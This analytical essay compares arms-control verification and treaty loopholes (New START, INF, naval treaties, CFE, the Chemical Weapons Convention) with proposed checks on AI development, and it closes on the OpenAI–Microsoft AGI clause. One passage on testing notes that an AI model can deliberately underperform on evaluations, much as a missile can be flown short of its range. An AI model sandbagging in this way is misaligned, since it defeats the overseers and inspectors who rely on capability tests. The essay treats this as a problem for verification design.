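New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedure for inspections. Suppose the United States wants to check a Russian base with missiles in silos. It gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team is coming, but doesn't say where the team will go. Up to ten inspectors land at one of two agreed airports. Within four hours, their leader names the base in writing. Within another hour, Russia must freeze the base, which means that no missile may leave and nobody may open a closed silo or start work on a missile's warheads. Russia must get the team there within 24 hours of the naming.

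At the base, a Russian officer tells the American inspectors how many warheads are on each deployed missile. The American team leader then chooses one missile to inspect, so Russia has to commit to a number for every missile before it knows which one the Americans will pick.

The inspectors use a satellite receiver to check the silo's coordinates against the database. They normally stand within 50 metres while the crew open the door, and they keep the silo's rim in view. The crew may take the front of the missile to a closed room and prepare it out of sight. The inspectors first search the room for spare warheads, then watch or seal the exits. The crew cover each reentry vehicle to hide its design. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to view the covered vehicles from no more than five metres away. If Russia declared four warheads, the inspectors' count matches the declaration when they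 see four covered vehicles.

If the crew says that a covered object isn't nuclear, they have to satisfy the inspectors, and may use a neutron detector to do so. The escort takes two readings, and the inspectors compare the average with a threshold. The threshold is calculated from the natural background radiation, using a multiple of its square root, because random counts normally vary by about their square root. If the average is at or below the threshold, the object counts as non-nuclear. The negotiators agreed in advance how to handle measurement error so that nobody would have to argue about it at the silo.

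Each country could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight to other sites. Suppose Russia, which had several hundred missiles, had put extra warheads on one in ten, and the Americans had spent all ten visits on missile bases, choosing one missile at random each time. The chance of missing every overloaded missile would have been 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so Russia would have faced a 65% chance of exposure in the first year. Overloading only two or three missiles would have been much less likely to be caught, but would have gained Russia almost nothing.

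### When the measurement itself is uncertain

The size of an underground explosion is much harder to establish than the number of cones, which inspectors can count exactly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. For years, each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves recorded by distant instruments.

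A seismologist measures the magnitude of the waves and works back to the yield, the energy of the explosion. A common form of the relationship is:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The problem was that *a* depends on the rock. The hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the cold, hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a higher reading from the Soviet site, and applying the Nevada formula to it would overestimate the yield. If *b* is roughly 0.75 and the rock added 0.3 to the magnitude, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 375 kilotons.

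In December 1985, President Reagan reported that the Soviet Union "has violated" several other agreements but "has likely violated" this treaty (Schneider 2026, *The INF Treaty and New START*). Some American seismologists, including Lynn Sykes, thought that correcting properly for the rock removed most of the evidence. More argument over the formula would not have settled the dispute. In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure an explosion directly at their test sites, then added on-site measurement to the treaty.

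The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. To judge how much missing material matters, it uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so a skilled designer could need less.

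The IAEA plans its inspections so that inspectors have a good chance of noticing if a significant quantity of material disappears. This is easy at a small store of sealed containers. But suppose a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure its flow to within 1%. The possible error is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity, so inspectors could not distinguish a theft from a measurement error by bookkeeping alone. The IAEA therefore adds seals and cameras. A drafter who sets a threshold for AI will also have to consider measurement error, and few contracts or laws would work if the error were as large as the threshold.

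### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed all their missiles in that range. After that there were none left to count, and a single new one would break the treaty. But observers can't see a missile's range the way they can see a silo. SALT II had defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it can cover "flying until fuel exhaustion". If a country tests the missile over a shorter distance, observers learn only that it can fly at least that far.

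In January 2014 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had told its NATO allies about a Russian test of a banned cruise missile. American officials published almost none of their evidence. The following month Schneider, a severe critic of Russia's record on arms control, tried to make the case from open sources. He believed the missile was the R-500. Russian newspapers had reported ranges for it of two to six times the limit, and in photographs it looked too big for a short-range missile. He also asked why Russia would add a cruise missile that flew at 250 metres a second to a system that already fired a ballistic missile at 2,100 metres a second. These were fair grounds for suspicion, but none was a measurement of the missile's range. The United States later named a different missile, the 9M729.

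In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, finally described the tests. He said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from fixed test launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so each test could look lawful on its own. Russia replied that the 9M729 was an improved short-range missile with a maximum range of 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the launcher and the missile's canister to foreign military officers and journalists. American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not prove how far the missile flew. Russia also made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

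Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Its Special Verification Commission was a meeting of the parties, with no judge and no power to order a test. The United States could not prove its case in public without exposing how it had tracked the flights, and Russia did not have to fly the missile until the tank was empty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, which ended the treaty.

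The definition's 500-kilometre threshold was precise and meant the same thing to Moscow and Washington. But by then the treaty had no method for measuring range that both sides had to accept.

### New START without inspectors

The last inspections under New START took place in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. The United States then stopped sending its own, and each country again had to monitor the other from outside.

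Without inspections, US findings became less certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that the US State Department continued to see no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. But the department's report for 2024 said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year. According to Schneider, the department said in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the limits more than once. He suggests that the real excess could be far larger, because no American has looked inside a Russian missile since March 2020. There is no public evidence of a far larger excess, but an inspection could have shown in an afternoon how many warheads a given missile carried.

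The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States apparently gave no formal reply before the deadline. Officials from both countries talked through the last night and left open the possibility of observing the limits informally. In June, Schneider wrote that the United States still appeared to be observing them.

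Either country could quickly deploy more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load its bombers with stored weapons within days or weeks, though loading missiles would take longer. The Federation also estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries filled every missile and bomber, but it considers a full build-up highly unlikely.

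A Federation researcher and Igor Morić of Princeton University have worked together on a treaty that would need no inspectors. Under their "Cooperative Technical Means", countries would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and bombers. Such a treaty would probably have to limit launchers alone or return to START I's assigned warhead numbers.

### What inspectors could count in AI

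Data centers are AI's counterpart to missile silos. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Researchers who design checks for AI agreements have mostly started with these chips and buildings, and several of their methods resemble those of arms control.

| Arms treaty method | Possible counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
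| Satellites that photograph silos | Satellites that find data centres | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Shared database and notices of movement | Register of chips and their owners | Many existing chips have no known owner |
| Serial numbers on missiles | Tracking each chip from the factory | Chips are small and easy to divert |
| Telemetry from flight tests | Sensors and logs that record what chips do | Much of the technology is unfinished |
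| Warhead inspections | Counting chips and rerunning samples of training | Neither reveals what a model can do |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of verifying chips into three tasks: monitoring those in known data centres, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. New chips are the easiest case because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips. Tracking chips from so few sources resembles monitoring the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

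Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They note that inspectors could start at once by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. But the parties would first have to define an "AI chip", and a developer might then switch to chips outside the definition.

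Finding hidden chips is the hardest of the three tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the one test they rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for.

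The importance of a hidden site depends on the agreement's threshold. Assume again that each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so with that threshold, treaty parties would mostly have to worry about sites that satellites can find. But the strictest of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which a container with 100 chips could reach in the same time. If the threshold has to fall as developers learn to do more with less computation, each reduction will make violations easier to hide.

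Known data centres need a different kind of check, because a chip training a banned model looks the same as one forecasting the weather. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer declares what it ran. Inspectors then rerun samples on chips that both sides trust, to confirm that the declared work produces the declared result. They also use sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computation the site performed. If 10,000 chips ran for 100 days at the rate above, they performed about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer that declared only 5 × 10^25 would have to explain the other 3.6 × 10^25.

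Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use devices attached from outside that intercept network traffic or measure power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Much of the hardware doesn't exist yet or has never been tested against a determined cheat. These last three methods could begin sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. The scheme uses satellite images, on which SALT II depended, only as a supplement.

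A model's abilities aren't visible. The trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and a photograph of the data centre would look the same whether the model could run a company or barely hold a conversation. SALT II's negotiators could ask for a closed bomb bay because an aircraft can't drop bombs through a solid floor. Chips have a rough equivalent in the speed of the connections between them, which large training runs need and several proposals would restrict. But nobody has identified a feature that a finished model must have to be general and that an inspector could look for.

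For the remaining option, testing, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to establish which model a developer really used and run agreed tests on it without learning its secrets. This would stop a developer from submitting a weaker model in its place. But an outside assessor who tests an AI model is in much the same position as the analysts who watched the 9M729 fly. The result shows only a minimum for what the system can do, because a model can underperform just as a missile can land short of its full range. Baker and colleagues add that even if inspectors could prove that a model stayed below a limit on computation or test scores, someone would still have to show that the limit addressed the danger.

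## How did states use exemptions and new labels?

The dispute over the 9M729 missile was about how far it could fly. In other disputes, everyone knew the facts but disagreed about which definition applied. A government could build a weapon to fit just inside a limit, rename it, assign it to a service the treaty did not mention, or choose the test that determined its category.

Some governments cheated by secretly breaking the terms they had agreed to. More of them used lawful avoidance, which means following the wording of the terms while defeating their purpose. Others relied on a tolerated fiction, a label that the other parties knew was doubtful but accepted because a dispute would have been worse for them.

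### Building up to the limit

In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed in Washington to limit their navies. The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), divides warships into three groups.

| Group | Definition | Limit on each ship | Limit on a navy's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Over 10,000 tons, or guns over 8 inches | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000 tons (US and Britain), 315,000 (Japan) |
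| Aircraft carriers | Over 10,000 tons, built exclusively to carry aircraft | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for two ships | 135,000 tons (US and Britain), 81,000 (Japan) |
| All other warships | Everything else | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None |

The last row has no total because the negotiators could not agree on one. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, they took the limit for each ship from Britain's Hawkins class of cruisers. A navy that could build as many cruisers as it could afford had little reason to make them smaller than its rivals' ships. The limit became the standard size for a "treaty cruiser", much as American limits on chip exports later became a design target for chip makers.

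The tonnage was "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores on board but "without fuel or reserve feed water" (spare water for the boilers). A cruiser rated at 10,000 tons could therefore leave port weighing 12,000 if it carried 2,000 tons of fuel. Designers could add range without using any of the limit, which suited navies that had to cross the Pacific. Guns and armour did count, so designers saved weight wherever they could to make room for them.

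Italy cheated by declaring its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons when they displaced more than 11,000 by the treaty's measure. No other navy had the right to inspect the ships and check the figure.

The United States stretched a treaty clause to justify two carriers that exceeded the weight limit. It converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which the treaty limited to 33,000 tons each, but they came out at about 36,000. American officials attributed the extra weight to a provision that let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt "retained" ships. But the navy was not rebuilding these two ships, because it had not yet finished them.

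Naval Gazing explains that the drafters restricted the guns on carriers so that nobody could put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier. They missed a simpler way around the limits, which was to build a small carrier. A ship had to exceed 10,000 tons to count as an "aircraft carrier", so a smaller one fell into the last row of the table, where no total applied. In 1929 Japan began building the Ryujo, a carrier that its designers had planned at about 8,000 tons. Its tonnage would not have counted toward Japan's 81,000-ton total for carriers.

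The parties closed this gap the next year, before Japan had finished the ship. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the new wording, which covers any warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The amendment was fairly easy because only one navy had started to use the gap and a conference was due anyway. The same 1930 treaty also lets a navy fit a flight deck to a cruiser without making it count as a carrier, provided the ship was not designed or adapted exclusively as one.

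### The cruiser with a flight deck

The Soviet Union built its largest warships at Nikolayev on the Black Sea. To reach the open ocean, they had to pass through the Turkish Straits, which Turkey controls under the Montreux Convention of 1936. Miller and Hine (1990) explain the rules in *Soviet Carriers in the Turkish Straits*, a study for the US Naval War College. The combined tonnage of foreign warships in the Straits may not exceed 15,000 tons at any time. Black Sea countries may send larger "capital ships" through one at a time, each escorted by up to two destroyers. But an annex on definitions excludes aircraft carriers from the capital ships, and the Convention's main text never mentions carriers. A 40,000-ton Soviet ship could therefore go through the Straits if it was a cruiser, but apparently not if it was a carrier.

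This may have been an accident, since the drafters copied the annex word for word from another treaty. The legal scholar F. David Froman thought it might have been deliberate. In 1936 the Soviet Union had no carriers and no plans for any, while Britain had eleven and Japan six. Vague wording would let the Black Sea states argue that foreign carriers had to stay out. If he was right, the Soviet Union later had to get its own ships around a rule it had wanted.

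On 18 July 1976 the Soviet ship Kiev sailed into the Mediterranean. *Kiev and the Montreux Convention* (Froman, 1977) describes it as having a 600-foot flight deck and carrying both helicopters and aeroplanes. The Soviet Union called it an "antisubmarine cruiser", and the Turkish port authorities accepted the label.

The label had some basis. The annex defines a carrier as a ship "designed or adapted primarily" for operating aircraft at sea, and the Kiev also carried heavy anti-ship missiles. Under the older test of an "exclusive" purpose, it would clearly not have counted as a carrier. The word "primarily" requires a comparison, so naval experts compared how much of the ship served its aircraft with how much served everything else. Miller and Hine found the experts' case for calling it a carrier convincing. Knight (1977), in *The Kiev and the Turkish Straits*, cites a Soviet writer's article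 of the same month, which made a second argument, that any ship belonging to a Black Sea state could pass, whatever its type. The Soviet Union still chose its label for the ship carefully, which suggests that it did not want to depend on that argument.

Turkey's NATO allies were disappointed. The Christian Science Monitor later reported that the Turkish government had given a legal reason, that the ship was formally classified as a "cruiser", and a political one, that a refusal might have led the Soviet Union to demand a revision of the Convention. Miller and Hine explain that Turkey feared a revision so much because the Convention gives it unique powers over a major international waterway, and nobody could have limited the agenda of a revision conference once it met. Moscow had a similar worry, because a conference might have opened the Black Sea to American warships. The United States supported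 free passage through straits everywhere, so it was badly placed to insist on a stricter ban.

Everyone who could challenge the label therefore had a reason not to. The Soviet Union still became careful about it. When an admiral in an interview called a later and larger ship, the 65,000-ton Tbilisi, an aircraft carrier, *Pravda* retracted the phrase and gave the official designation as "aircraft carrying heavy cruiser". Miller and Hine predicted that Turkey would let the ship through without comment and advised NATO to accept this. The ship, by then renamed the Admiral Kuznetsov, passed in December 1991. The Turkish Foreign Ministry maintains that Turkey has applied the Convention properly and impartially for more than eight decades.

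### Tanks in the navy

In November 1990, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limits tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Under Article III, in the text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, all such equipment in the area counts toward the limits, with seven exceptions. These include museum pieces, equipment awaiting export, and certain vehicles belonging to internal security forces.

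The signatories exchanged equipment figures on the day they signed, and the Soviet figures left out thousands of items. Around that time, the Soviet army had transferred three motorized rifle divisions to the navy as "naval infantry" and "coastal defence". The negotiations had not covered naval forces, so the Soviet generals argued that the divisions' tanks no longer counted, although they were the same tanks and still on land. Including smaller holdings in the rocket forces and civil defence, the disputed equipment came to almost 5,500 items.

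The other 21 signatories rejected the argument, since none of the seven exceptions mentions the navy. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, refused to concede and told the Soviet defence minister "Over my dead body!", which the Federation's chapter on the dispute takes as its title. In February 1991 the US government announced that it would not send the treaty to the Senate. In March the Soviet Union offered to count half of the disputed weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. 'Half a Loaf' on European Arms Treaty*, but the United States held out for more. Secretary of State James Baker told his Soviet counterpart that 22 countries had signed and "only one has changed the rules".

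In May President Gorbachev sent his chief of staff, General Moiseyev, to Washington with new proposals, and the parties settled in June. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lets the naval units keep their 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces but obliges the Soviet Union to give up the same number of each elsewhere. Equipment based on land would now count "irrespective of assignment", apart from listed exceptions, so the Soviet Union would no longer gain by moving anything else to the navy.

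The drafters worded the deal so that neither side had to admit that it had misread Article III. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the American commentary on the deal, explains how they did this. Instead of calling the naval tanks "limited by the Treaty", they referred to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which described the tanks without settling whether the treaty applied to them. Half of the 933 tanks had to go within the treaty area, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round this up to 467 after American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5.

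The settlement also let the Soviet Union meet part of its obligation by relabelling vehicles. It could remove the seats along one side of 753 troop carriers and weld in ammunition racks, which made them "look-alikes", a category the treaty does not limit. Everyone had agreed to the relabelling in advance, and the conversion reduced the vehicles' ability to carry troops.

Stanislav Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gives a more complicated account in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. He writes that Moiseyev's American counterpart suggested moving the divisions to the Interior Ministry, where they would count as internal security forces, and that Moscow took the advice. This could have worked only in part, because the exemption covers armoured vehicles and some helicopters but not tanks or artillery. The Soviet Union had already conceded this in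 February 1991.

A far larger transfer caused less trouble. By Soviet figures, the country had moved more than half of its tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles out of the treaty area between July 1988 and the signing, mostly by sending them east of the Urals. The treaty did not apply there, so the move was lawful. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government gave the other parties only a political promise to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the items beyond the Urals. The other parties had little ground to complain about the move itself, because the treaty was meant to get equipment out of the area. The naval transfer left the tanks within reach of the same borders, and the objection to it had force because the United States could still refuse to ratify.

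### One long flight

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles did not cover ranges above 5,500 kilometres. Article VII defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance its owner had flown it. This was easy to check because observers can track a ballistic missile's flight, but the owner chose how far to fly the missile and what payload it carried.

*Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (Rehbein and Swegle, 2025) lists six Russian tests of a missile called the RS-26, or Rubezh. The first, in 2011, failed. In May 2012 the missile flew about 5,700 kilometres from northern Russia to Kamchatka, 200 kilometres past the treaty's upper limit. The other four flights, from October 2012 to March 2015, covered about 2,000 kilometres each, and at least one carried several warheads.

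A missile flies farther with a lighter load. Rehbein and Swegle think the long flight may have carried only a dummy weight, and doubt the missile could have gone as far with several real warheads. The same missile could then count as intercontinental with one payload and intermediate-range with another. START I had addressed this problem for bombers by fixing the load at 7,500 kilograms. Article VII fixed no load for ballistic missiles, much as the contract that required a score on ARC-AGI-3 named no harness.

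A short test flight is weak evidence that a missile is an intermediate-range weapon, because most intercontinental missiles can hit targets well inside their maximum range. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* points out that the US Navy once flew a Trident missile only 2,200 kilometres, and nobody took it for an intermediate-range weapon. The RS-26 looked suspicious because one flight went just over the intercontinental threshold while the test programme was concentrated far below it.

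An intercontinental missile was exempt from the INF Treaty but counted under New START, so it would still have used part of Russia's quota under that treaty. Russia had some leeway there too, because a new missile remained a "prototype" under New START until its owner deployed it or launched more than twenty, and its characteristics were not final until then. Russia planned to exhibit the missile to American inspectors in November 2015, which would have helped to settle its status, but it postponed the exhibition and never held it.

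Members of the US Congress demanded a ruling on which treaty covered the RS-26. Schneider listed the missile among Russia's violations and "circumventions", his word for weapons that provide a banned capability through loopholes. The State Department was more cautious. It found the 9M729 in violation in every annual report from 2014 to 2018, but the Obama administration did not accuse Russia over the RS-26, a decision that was probably right given the wording of Article VII.

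Russia dropped the RS-26 from its procurement plans in 2018, reportedly for lack of money, and the INF Treaty ended the next year. In November 2024 a Russian missile hit a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon described it as an intermediate-range missile based on the RS-26, while Ukrainian intelligence named a different design. If the Pentagon was right, a design that had qualified as intercontinental by 200 kilometres was first used in war as an intermediate-range missile, which is what its critics had always said it was.

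### A definition based on purpose

Renaming a substance does not exempt it from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Article II counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint ink that can be converted to mustard gas in one step. A few drums of it at an ink factory are lawful, but several hundred tonnes at an artillery depot would be very hard to justify as serving a permitted purpose.

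Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is meant for, so the Convention supplements the definition with three lists of chemicals that governments must declare. The strictest list includes nerve agents such as sarin, and a country may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on it. The lists guide inspections but do not limit the definition. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was on none of the lists, but it was still a chemical weapon because of what they used it for. The parties added Novichok agents to the strictest list the following year.

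The weak point of the Chemical Weapons Convention is its list of permitted purposes, which includes "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The Convention does not define law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 people. Over 120 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. Russia could call this law enforcement. Only in December 2021 did the other parties decide, over Russia's opposition, that spraying such drugs does not count as law enforcement.

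This kind of definition would be hard to transfer to general AI. A chemical plant makes a few products, each with a stated use, while the developer of a general model sells it for almost any purpose and often learns only afterwards what customers do with it.

### How the United States reread its own rule

A state can also reinterpret a rule without changing the weapon or the text. In 1987 the United States and six allies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of shared export guidelines that is not based on a treaty. Members agree on a strong presumption against exporting any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. They must also consider whether a buyer could trade payload for range, which addresses the problem the RS-26 later raised.

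The guidelines explicitly include drones. That mattered little in 1987, but the American Reaper, a large armed drone, exceeds both limits several times over. Meanwhile, China, which is not a member, was selling armed drones to countries the United States had turned down.

The United States first tried to change the rule, but after about two years of talks it still lacked the unanimous agreement that changes require. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they fell below the threshold for the strict rule, although the guidelines contain no speed test. This exempted the Reaper but not fast cruise missiles. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft, which the regime does not cover.

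Some US senators and arms control groups objected in 2020. The other members could not overrule the United States, because the guidelines let each government decide on its own exports. They can, however, adopt the American reading for drones they want to sell.

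## What happened to the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft?

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, it received a licence to OpenAI's technology that would end once OpenAI had built AGI. Over the next seven years the two companies changed the test for AGI, who would decide whether it had been met, and what would happen if it was. In April 2026 they replaced the clause with fixed dates. OpenAI never formally declared AGI, so nobody applied any version of the clause.

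| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decided | What a finding would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
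| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

### A licence for everything short of AGI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity. It soon needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a subsidiary whose investors' profits were capped. A 2018 term sheet, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), advised investors to think of their money as a donation and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

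OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft in return for a $1 billion investment. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starts the clause's public history with that phrase. The licence was to exclude AGI, which would stay under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit.

The contract remained confidential until the spring of 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses almost the same definition, but refers to "systems" rather than "a system". Under the charter, one model that writes software and another that answers customer calls might qualify together. The contract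 seems to require a single system that can do both and much else, which would delay a finding that AGI had been achieved and so favour Microsoft. OpenAI could have argued that a bundle of models sold as one product is a system.

OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether AGI had arrived. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Willison says it would have voided all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft could have kept selling the models it already had under GeekWire's account, but under Willison's it would have had to rebuild Copilot, its AI assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models.

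On either reading, OpenAI gained from an early finding that AGI had been reached, while Microsoft gained from a late one. OpenAI also had the power to make that finding, and the definition was too vague to give Microsoft much basis for disputing it.

Microsoft had other kinds of power. It had contributed 85% of the investors' money, so it could block "Major Decisions", which needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority. According to an internal OpenAI memo, these included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. The memo apparently did not list a declaration of AGI. But Microsoft could have sued over a declaration, or refused to supply the additional money and computers that OpenAI needed to build its next model.

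Microsoft's executives probably thought they gave up little by accepting the clause. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had written in early 2018 that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected most of Microsoft's money to come from selling cloud computing. She was also unimpressed by OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, noting that it was "larger than 90% of public companies".

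### One hundred billion dollars

By 2023 the licence was worth much more. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Microsoft was investing another $10 billion. That January, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial.

The two companies signed a new agreement that year. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described the agreement's test for AGI, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion.

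This test describes intelligence poorly, for the reasons Hendrycks and colleagues gave, but it makes more sense as a contract term. The charity had promised investors a capped return, after which the benefits of AGI would go to everyone else. The $100 billion was that cap, so Microsoft could expect to keep its licence until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay investors everything they were owed. In 2023, the finance columnist Matt Levine had imagined OpenAI ending the arrangement by handing investors a cheque for their capped return.

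But the reported wording refers to an ability to generate $100 billion in profits, which is a forecast that an accountant can't confirm the way they could confirm past earnings. The reported test also has no time limit. A product that earns $5 billion a year will have earned $100 billion after twenty years, so OpenAI could have argued that any lasting and profitable product had the ability from the start. Microsoft would have replied that no product in this industry lasts that long. If the board had won the argument, Microsoft would have lost its licence before most of the profits had been earned.

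The parties could have closed this gap by writing "has generated". That would have suited Microsoft, because profits were still far below the required sum. Quartz (2026) reports testimony that Microsoft's total revenue through its relationship with OpenAI had reached only about $9.5 billion, and profit would have been smaller. But the change would have created a new problem for OpenAI. Spending reduces profit, so OpenAI would have delayed its own trigger by putting everything it earned into the next model.

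### The people who would have decided

The board members responsible for deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI did not always know what the company was releasing. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the launch as a research preview of existing technology, which was a fair reason not to treat it as a major event. A finding of AGI would also have depended on what managers chose to tell the board.

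A year later the board fired Altman, and Microsoft heard about it 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Microsoft had by then invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, whose members could have declared AGI with as little notice. Within a day Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later put the cost at roughly $25 billion.

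Altman returned after five days, and a new board replaced most of the old one. Messages that became public in the lawsuit show him going through candidates with Nadella and other Microsoft executives. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, answered "Strong strong no" to another. GeekWire compares this to a "shadow veto". Nothing in the messages suggests that anyone was thinking about the AGI clause, but Microsoft was helping to choose the people who would apply it. A contract that names a decision-maker also has to control how that person is appointed, or the parties will fight over the appointment instead.

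### The panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit company with an ordinary one that could raise more money. The change needed Microsoft's approval, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing it by the end of the year. Microsoft could therefore bargain hard, and it wanted to weaken the AGI clause, among other terms.

The two sides also had to agree on what OpenAI was worth. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, estimated between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, estimated $353 billion. The eventual figure was $500 billion, which Altman testified was the market price between a willing buyer and a willing seller, "so I won't argue with it". Two experts on AGI could easily disagree as widely as the banks did, but there is no market to show which of them is right.

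According to OpenAI's announcement of the new agreement (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. A verified declaration would no longer end Microsoft's rights to models and products, which would continue through 2032 and include models built after AGI, with safety guardrails.

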